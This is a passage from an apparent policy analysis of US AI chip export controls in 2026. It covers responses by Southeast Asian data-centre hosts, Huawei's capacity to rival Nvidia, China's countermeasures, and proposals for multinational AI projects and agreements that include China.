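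The November rule gives Malaysia less to lose from tightening checks on tenants, because operators may lose many of these customers whatever it does. Malaysia also needs new chips more than most hosts do. It had 5,438 megawatts of data centres in development, four times its operating capacity. If stricter checks would persuade the United States to approve chips for those sites, the approvals would probably be worth more to Malaysia than its remaining Chinese business.

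#### Singapore asks for trusted status

Singapore said on 17 November that it had begun talks with the United States about trusted access for companies in Singapore. It has less Chinese business to lose than Malaysia and depends more on its reputation. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told CNA that Singapore could become more attractive to investors if it shows it has the problem under control.

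Singapore's legal position allows this because the country prosecutes commercial fraud, as The Standard's *Caught in the crossfire* points out. A company that lies to a supplier about where its servers are going may break Singaporean law even if sending them there does not. In February 2025 police arrested three men over sales of servers with Nvidia chips that later went to Malaysia. This approach lets Singapore help the United States without accepting that Congress can legislate for it, much as a 1987 exchange of letters did for Finland. It works less well against remote access, where an operator may not have lied to its supplier.

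The UAE has found trusted status valuable, but it negotiated as a large investor in the United States and may have to give up ownership of its main AI companies.

If Singapore alone gets trusted status, its neighbours could take the Chinese customers that Singapore refuses, as in Elsayyad and Konrad's model. Or their own companies, seeing Singaporean competitors get chips faster, could press their governments to ask for the same terms, as companies in neutral Europe did. Asking for the same terms seems more likely in Malaysia, which has so many data centres waiting for chips. A host with plenty of chips and no plans to expand would have more reason to take the Chinese customers.

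#### Thailand and Indonesia have weaker laws

Thailand has an export control framework but has not fully implemented it, according to Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher at the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute quoted by CNA. Investors put $9 billion into Thai data centres in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with $4 billion in Malaysia. Eco-Business reports that allegations in May linked a Bangkok company involved in the country's national AI plans to a scheme to divert chips.

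Thailand may be deliberately ignoring violations, or it may just be slow to enforce its rules. The large Chinese share, the barely used law and the suspect's official connections suggest the first. However, governments are slow to implement many laws, and Thailand had little reason to hurry while American rules on renting were unclear. Its behaviour in 2027 will be better evidence, because if it still does not enforce its framework when doing so could help its companies get chips, carelessness will be a less convincing explanation.

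Indonesia comes closest to being a careless host. Wihardja says it has no dedicated export control law and relies on scattered customs and trade rules, so a company may be able to import chips and re-export them without clear legal consequences. The experts CNA interviewed hope the American rule will push Indonesia to pass a proper law. Indonesia had 468 megawatts of data centre capacity in operation in 2026, about a third as much as Malaysia. An opinion article in The Jakarta Post argues that Singapore's troubles give Indonesia an opening, because it has a large home market, plenty of energy and an industrial island, Batam, close to Singapore. But Indonesia now needs licences too, so it can hardly replace Singapore as a chip supplier without better controls.

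#### Brazil and the politics of protest

President Lula da Silva of Brazil was a guest at a summit in Manila, where President Ferdinand Marcos Jr of the Philippines spoke about the need for more varied partnerships. Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada sat with them. None of this changed anyone's access to chips. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, read it as a signal that Southeast Asia refuses to be a pawn in the rivalry between the United States and China, but who sat together is weak evidence for that.

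Brazil still has a better case for complaint than the other four. The United States said that all five countries carried a higher than normal risk of diversion to China, but most of the publicly reported cases were in Southeast Asia. It would be easier to tell whether the decision was fair if the United States published evidence about Brazil, or a standard Brazil could meet to get off the list.

#### Disclosure is the missing response

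Nobody knows how much of Southeast Asia's computing serves China. Natixis puts the Chinese-linked share of capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia at 32%, but at up to 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. Governments could narrow this range by requiring data centres to tell a regulator, in confidence, who rents more than a set amount of computing power. So far, it is mainly the US government that has pressed for such information. It wants suppliers to find out how data centres check their customers.

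Disclosure would do an operator little harm unless its customers came for secrecy, so a disclosure rule would also help distinguish havens from cheap hosts. If many customers left when a country introduced the rule, that country had been a haven.

A host may fear that its customers will move to a neighbouring country if it is the first to require disclosure. Southeast Asian governments already compete for data centres with tax breaks. Vietnam Investment Review's *Regional cooperation crucial as Southeast Asia’s AI boom accelerates* lists a 10% tax rate for 15 years in Vietnam, up to eight years without tax in Thailand and tax breaks of up to 20 years in Indonesia. It argues that such offers weaken each government's bargaining power. A common ASEAN disclosure rule would remove the fear of going first. It would also give the members something to offer the United States jointly, although Singapore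 is already negotiating for its own companies.

### Does the business move to other hosts?

It is too early to tell whether businesses will move, but the American rule gives some more reason to than others. A Chinese developer gains little legally by leaving Malaysia for the Philippines, because the limit on Chinese customers applies in both. It would benefit only if officials there checked less carefully, or if it split its work between sites small enough to stay under the limit. A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers can avoid the new licence requirement by putting its next chips in the Philippines. The requirement could therefore drive away more of the harmless business than of the business it was meant to stop.

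Natixis expects effects outside the five countries. It mentions deals in Japan that are under review and says the rule may also cover ByteDance's data centres in Finland. Japan and Finland are rich countries with capable regulators, so their governments could check Chinese customers there more closely. Moonshot's search for chips in Europe shows that Chinese companies are looking for capacity in new places, but not that they have found enough.

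Within Southeast Asia, Vietnam and the Philippines are the obvious candidates because the November rule did not add either to the list, but neither could absorb much business quickly. In February 2026 Malaysia had more than half of the data centre capacity under construction across Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines. Michael Freeman of the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend expected a surge of projects in Vietnam once one or two had shown that its permit system worked, and said structural barriers were slowing projects in the Philippines.

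Bank deposits can move faster than data centres, but most of the response that Johannesen and Zucman measured still came at least two quarters after a treaty. If chips follow a similar pattern, shipments to host states outside the list should start to rise by the middle of 2027, going first to buildings that already have spare power.

Researchers could then copy the bank study's design, comparing chip deliveries to Malaysia and the Philippines before and after November 2026. They would need to separate Chinese customers from others, because a rise in Philippine deliveries could simply mean that local companies had avoided a licence. The data may be inadequate, because the monthly reports that American companies must file to use their exemption cover only the five listed countries. Officials will therefore know less about unlisted countries, where business is most likely to go.

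American lawmakers are trying to add further export controls to the annual defence bill. If the United States responds to each new route by listing another country, hosting will become more profitable in the countries that remain unlisted. It could instead announce what checks any host must carry out to receive large numbers of chips, and apply the same standard to the Philippines, Finland and its own cloud companies.

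## How rival suppliers of chips respond

A common standard for hosts works only while they need the chips that come with it. If Malaysia could replace its Nvidia orders with similar Chinese chips, it would have less reason to check its customers in exchange for American chips. Specialists in export controls use the term "foreign availability" when a buyer can get a comparable product, in the quantity it needs, from a supplier that the controls do not bind.

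Foreign availability means that a rival supplier offers a comparable chip, while backfilling means that a rival has made the sale that an export control blocked. Either can occur without the other. A Malaysian company may prefer Nvidia even if a comparable Chinese chip is on offer. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chip may settle for a much weaker one from Huawei, which is backfilling, but the control still has some effect because the company gets less computing power than it wanted.

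### How controls can strengthen a rival

Export controls may also create foreign availability. When they take the leading seller out of a market, a rival sells to the leading seller's customers instead. The rival spends part of the income on research and factories, and its new customers find faults that it can fix in the next chip. Once its chips are good enough, the controls withhold little that buyers can't get elsewhere. *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a "virtuous cycle".

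Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese customers spend $50 billion a year on AI chips, and that a Chinese chipmaker must spend $30 billion on research to match the controlled chip. The chipmaker spends a fifth of its sales revenue on research. With 20% of the market, it spends $2 billion a year and takes 15 years to match the chip. If controls raise its share to 60%, it spends $6 billion a year and takes five years.

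But if the rival's factories can make only $12 billion worth of chips a year, it spends $2.4 billion a year and needs 12.5 years, even with the whole market to itself. Scarcity would let it charge more, but if it raised prices by half and its costs stayed the same, it would still need a little over eight years. The feedback is therefore strong only if the rival can expand production. It also requires chips that are good enough for customers' work and customers who are willing to adopt the rival's software.

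Chinese chipmakers' sales have grown much as predicted. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Nvidia's share of the AI chips shipped to Chinese data centres fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to figures from research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 of these chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, according to Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026).

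These chip counts don't account for differences in computing power. Judging from Epoch AI's estimates, an average Huawei chip of 2026 has about 60% of the computing power of an H100. If Nvidia shipped mostly H200s, it still supplied about twice as much computing power as Huawei.

Some of the growth would have happened without controls. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, increased its revenue sevenfold in a year, but Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* reports that the company credits new capacity and a shortage that pushed up memory prices. Nvidia says in its annual report that its exclusion from China helped competitors build larger groups of customers and developers, which supports the feedback argument, but Nvidia is not an independent source because it wants to sell to China.

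The example also assumes that the leading supplier's chips stay the same. Nvidia keeps improving its chips, and Epoch AI expects the gap in raw performance between Nvidia's best chip and Huawei's to grow from about sevenfold to 17.5-fold in 2027. So far the controls have clearly helped Huawei sell more chips but have not helped it catch up with Nvidia.

### Can China make enough chips?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. In computing power, Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei's production depends heavily on which memory it can get.

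| Huawei chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign high-bandwidth memory, from a stockpile or smugglers |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips need foreign memory. Chinese firms stockpiled this memory before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling could raise this, but even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled memory as China could supply to it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls its estimates of smuggling highly speculative.

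Chinese memory makers are having trouble filling the gap. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reports that CXMT plans to start making HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory, but only 20–30% of its chips are usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At those rates, CXMT has to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of usable ones. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making such memory in volume in late November. If that is right, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory may be too high.

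Factories that make the processors are also short of capacity. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) describe 15 Chinese companies competing for the same advanced production lines at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

Others think these limits are easing. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would no longer limit Huawei's production by the end of that year. Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese report on the Wall Street Journal's findings, adds that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, expects the capacity shortage to ease noticeably in about five years. He told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind American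 ones and that capacity was their only real problem.

The forecast for 2025 was too optimistic. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company could not meet demand even in China. Plans for 2030 may also slip, and more processors would be of limited use without enough memory. Epoch AI considered an optimistic case in which China makes 18 times as many wafers for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year, at most 18% of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

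The two views are therefore closer than they seem. China may well meet much more of its own demand for AI chips by 2030, but neither view gives much reason to expect Chinese suppliers to replace Nvidia elsewhere by then.

#### The tools China can still buy

Huawei's main long-term plan is to stack layers of processor circuits, because SMIC can't shrink the circuits further without EUV machines. Huawei calls this method LogicFolding and plans to use it in its AI chips from 2030. Stacking requires machines that bond the layers with great precision, and most of these are outside the export controls. The leading suppliers include Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria. Chinese customers accounted for about 27% of Besi's sales in the first six months of 2025, and 45% in the final quarter.

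An agreement among producer states could cover these bonding machines, and it would probably work better if it took effect before Chinese factories had bought what they need. But the feedback argument also applies to tools. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026, and it would gain customers if European companies had to leave the Chinese market.

### Good enough for which buyers?

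How well Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's depends on the task. The Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic performance of the four-year-old H100. A developer training a frontier model would need many more Ascend chips than H100s, and much more electricity.

The difference is smaller for running a finished model, because a chip then spends much of its time loading the model's weights from memory. Huawei's 950DT can move 4 terabytes a second and Nvidia's B300 can move 8. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000. At those prices, both offer the same memory speed per dollar. But The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%. If $20,000 was the old price, the B300 now offers 60% more memory speed per dollar.

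Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system can link 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Such systems use a lot of power, and Huawei has not published the data-flow figures outsiders need to judge them. A host with cheap electricity might accept the power use, especially if it can't buy from Nvidia.

Software is a bigger obstacle for developers who have a choice. They have written most of their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for using its chips, and moving them to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, takes work. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

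Adoption has improved since then. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to Huawei's chips and did not give Nvidia the same early access. It also plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Alibaba avoids much of the problem by renting out its own chips through its cloud, so customers don't have to install the chips or adapt their software. More than 650 outside customers were using Alibaba's chips in August.

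Leading Chinese labs still train their models largely on Nvidia chips. Business Today's *Jensen Huang exit* describes a Reuters investigation that found over $3 billion of Chinese data centre projects designed around restricted Nvidia processors. That figure includes buildings and planned projects, so it overstates spending on chips, but it shows that many Chinese buyers do not yet regard domestic chips as a full substitute for Nvidia's.

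### Sales to other countries

Huawei has no plans for a full international rollout of its AI chips. Xu said the company supplies limited quantities to some countries where demand is particularly strong, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The Chinese government nevertheless supports a campaign to export Chinese AI technology, and a few well-chosen sales could advance that campaign without taking many chips from Chinese customers.

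The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* reported in September that the government was leaning towards Huawei's 910C for a $494 million project to keep national data under its own control. Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. If it spent the whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, it would buy fewer than 25,000, under 2% of Huawei's output for 2026.

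China could not replace the United States as a supplier to the Gulf. The United States planned to approve 500,000 chips a year for the United Arab Emirates. At the average computing power of Nvidia's 2026 chips, these would equal nearly 2 million H100s, more than twice Huawei's entire output. A country can therefore already get enough chips from non-American suppliers for a small government project, but not enough to become a centre for AI.

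A Chinese offer can help a buyer even if no sale follows. Huawei's bid to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government led American officials to work on a rival offer. Malaysia can also use Chinese offers to seek better American ones, but with more risk. The United States warned in 2025 that using Huawei's 910C chip could break American export rules, and Malaysia needs American approval for far more chips than Huawei could supply.

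### China's other responses

#### Rare earths

China has limited exports of critical minerals, including rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Liu and Lee note that it has also complained to the World Trade Organization about American chip controls. Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race* describes the mineral limits as China's counterpart to the chip controls and suggests that each side hopes to solve its own shortage before the other does.

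China's limits on mineral exports gave the United States a strong reason to look for other suppliers, which is one of the aims of Pax Silica. The limits did not prevent the chip rule of November 2026, although fear of losing minerals may have kept the United States from going further. Each restriction also makes mines and refineries outside China more profitable, so China risks strengthening its foreign competitors, just as American chip restrictions risk strengthening the competitors of American chip companies.

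#### Steering buyers towards Chinese chips

Chinese regulators have privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia and publicly raised security concerns about its products. According to the Taiwanese report, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told large users of AI chips that anyone who refused to use domestic chips was a traitor. Officials had taken offence when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep the country dependent on American technology.

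This pressure has helped Chinese chipmakers win customers, but it has hurt companies that need computing power now. Huawei already sells every chip it can make, so keeping H200s out of China adds little to its sales this year and mostly leaves Chinese AI developers with fewer chips. Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers have raised their prices by 20–50% as memory became more expensive.

China's policy of protecting its chip market makes more sense as a long-term investment, because a guaranteed market gives companies a reason to build factories and adapt their software. The policy also weakens the usual conclusion from the feedback argument, that the United States should sell more chips to China. The Chinese government might protect its market even if the United States lifted its controls.

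#### An organisation and offers to poorer countries

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he said the next day that AI could not be governed by a handful of countries or companies.

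Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), a Greek report, says he also wants China to work on AI with ASEAN, the Arab League and the African Union.

WAICO has given China a forum with about as many members as Pax Silica and a claim to speak for states that American rules leave out. Its published aims, to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, are as general as Pax Silica's, and the Chinese accounts describe no obligation for members to limit exports or share chips. Places on training courses help a country with few engineers but don't give it compute. China's open-weight models have probably done more for such countries, because these countries can use the models immediately.

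### States that pool their resources

States that distrust both suppliers could try to build frontier models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes this for "AI bridge powers", states with good researchers and some computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the memo, whose 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

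The economic case is that training a model costs the same for one country as for ten, while using it takes more computing power for each extra user. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site based on the memo, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. If ten states split the cost of a $6.6 billion training run equally, each would pay $660 million.

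The memo projects costs for 2028 by taking one recent system in each case and assuming that costs keep growing at their past rate. It projects that the cost of a leading training run will grow 2.4-fold a year, from about $0.5 billion in 2025. The cost of the computing cluster to train on would grow 1.9-fold a year, from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028. The memo quotes a warning that this method has significant limitations. It also notes that Anthropic's chief executive had expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, while the memo's projection for that year is $1.15 billion.

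Even at the lower prices, funding would be tight. The European Union has committed over €20 billion to AI computing, which would buy roughly one leading cluster of 2028. A frontier developer also has to pay for failed experiments and start again with each generation. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in known clusters, about 7% of the American total. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. These would help a lot if they open on time and governments let one project use them together.

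The memo reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, a country other than the United States and China. Because this includes people who grew up in India, for example, but have spent their whole careers in California, the figure suggests how many researchers might feel some tie to a bridge power, but not how many would move. Abecassis and colleagues think a well-paid project with a public purpose could bring many of them back, but it would have to compete with American companies that can offer both high salaries and the newest chips.

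The most serious doubt about the project is whether it can get enough chips. The memo acknowledges in its notes that the project would need American processors, and assumes that access to them will continue. An American-led agreement could therefore delay or stop this attempt to depend less on America, and Huawei has too few chips to replace the American supply. The partnership would be stronger if the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined, because they make tools and memory that American companies need.

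Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus as evidence that states can build complex technology together. They accept that a frontier AI project would have to move much faster. CERN publishes its results openly, but members of an AI partnership would have to decide who may hold the model's weights and who may sell the model.

A less ambitious project might be worth more to its members. They can already download Chinese open-weight models only months behind the frontier, so a joint model a year behind would add little today. It would become very useful if China stopped releasing its best weights. States could prepare for that by sharing researchers, data and a medium-sized cluster, at a fraction of the cost of matching the leading American companies.

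### When an agreement should include China

An agreement that includes China makes little sense if members mainly want to keep China's armed forces and AI developers behind their own. Huawei will produce so little computing power in 2026 that a coalition of the other producers would control nearly all the new supply. Even in the optimistic case for Huawei's output in 2030, outsiders would have few places to buy large numbers of chips.

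The answer changes if members want to stop anyone, anywhere, from training a model they consider too dangerous. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output would fill 29 clusters, each with the computing power of 30,000 H100s and able to do a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months. The real number would be lower because Huawei's software gets less out of each chip. But one such cluster might be enough to train a dangerous model, and a coalition without China would have no say over any of them.

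If China joined, it could also help stop sales that the other producers can't stop themselves. Its customs officers could look for smuggled chips, and its government could stop Huawei from supplying a buyer that the others had refused. Chinese companies would have less reason to smuggle if they could buy some chips legally. In return, the other members would have to give up part of their lead, so China could end up with more compute even if the agreement stopped more of these sales.

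Trust would be harder to build if China were a member. Singapore and the United States struggled to share information about one cloud company, and American investigators would be even less willing to tell Chinese officials how they trace smuggled chips. Giving China a veto would also be risky, as Russia's behaviour in the Wassenaar Arrangement shows. Members could avoid that risk by agreeing on a few fixed rules, such as inspecting every cluster above a certain size, and leaving decisions about chipmaking tools to a separate group.

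Including China would help most with enforcement, because China, unlike any American ally, could punish the United States for breaking the rules. It could withhold minerals or resume unrestricted chip sales, and the United States could cut off chips and memory if China cheated. Such threats work only if each side can see what the other is doing, and neither government has let the other's inspectors count the chips in its data centres.

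States can use different agreements for different purposes. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which limits exports that could help other countries build nuclear weapons, while CoCom was restricting Western sales to the Soviet Union. Producer states could similarly control chipmaking tools through an agreement that excludes China, and separately agree with China on which customers neither side will supply. China would probably ask why it should turn away buyers on behalf of governments that restrict its own purchases. The Soviet Union cooperated because it did not want more nuclear powers either, so the joint agreement would have to address dangers that China also fears, such as criminals obtaining powerful cyberattack tools.

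Producer states probably have more to offer China now than they will in 2030, when China expects to make many more chips and much more of its own memory. But its refusal of the H200 suggests that finished chips would not persuade it to join an agreement. High-bandwidth memory might, since Chinese companies pay several times the normal price for it through unofficial channels. It is also what Huawei most needs in order to supply the buyers that other producers refuse.
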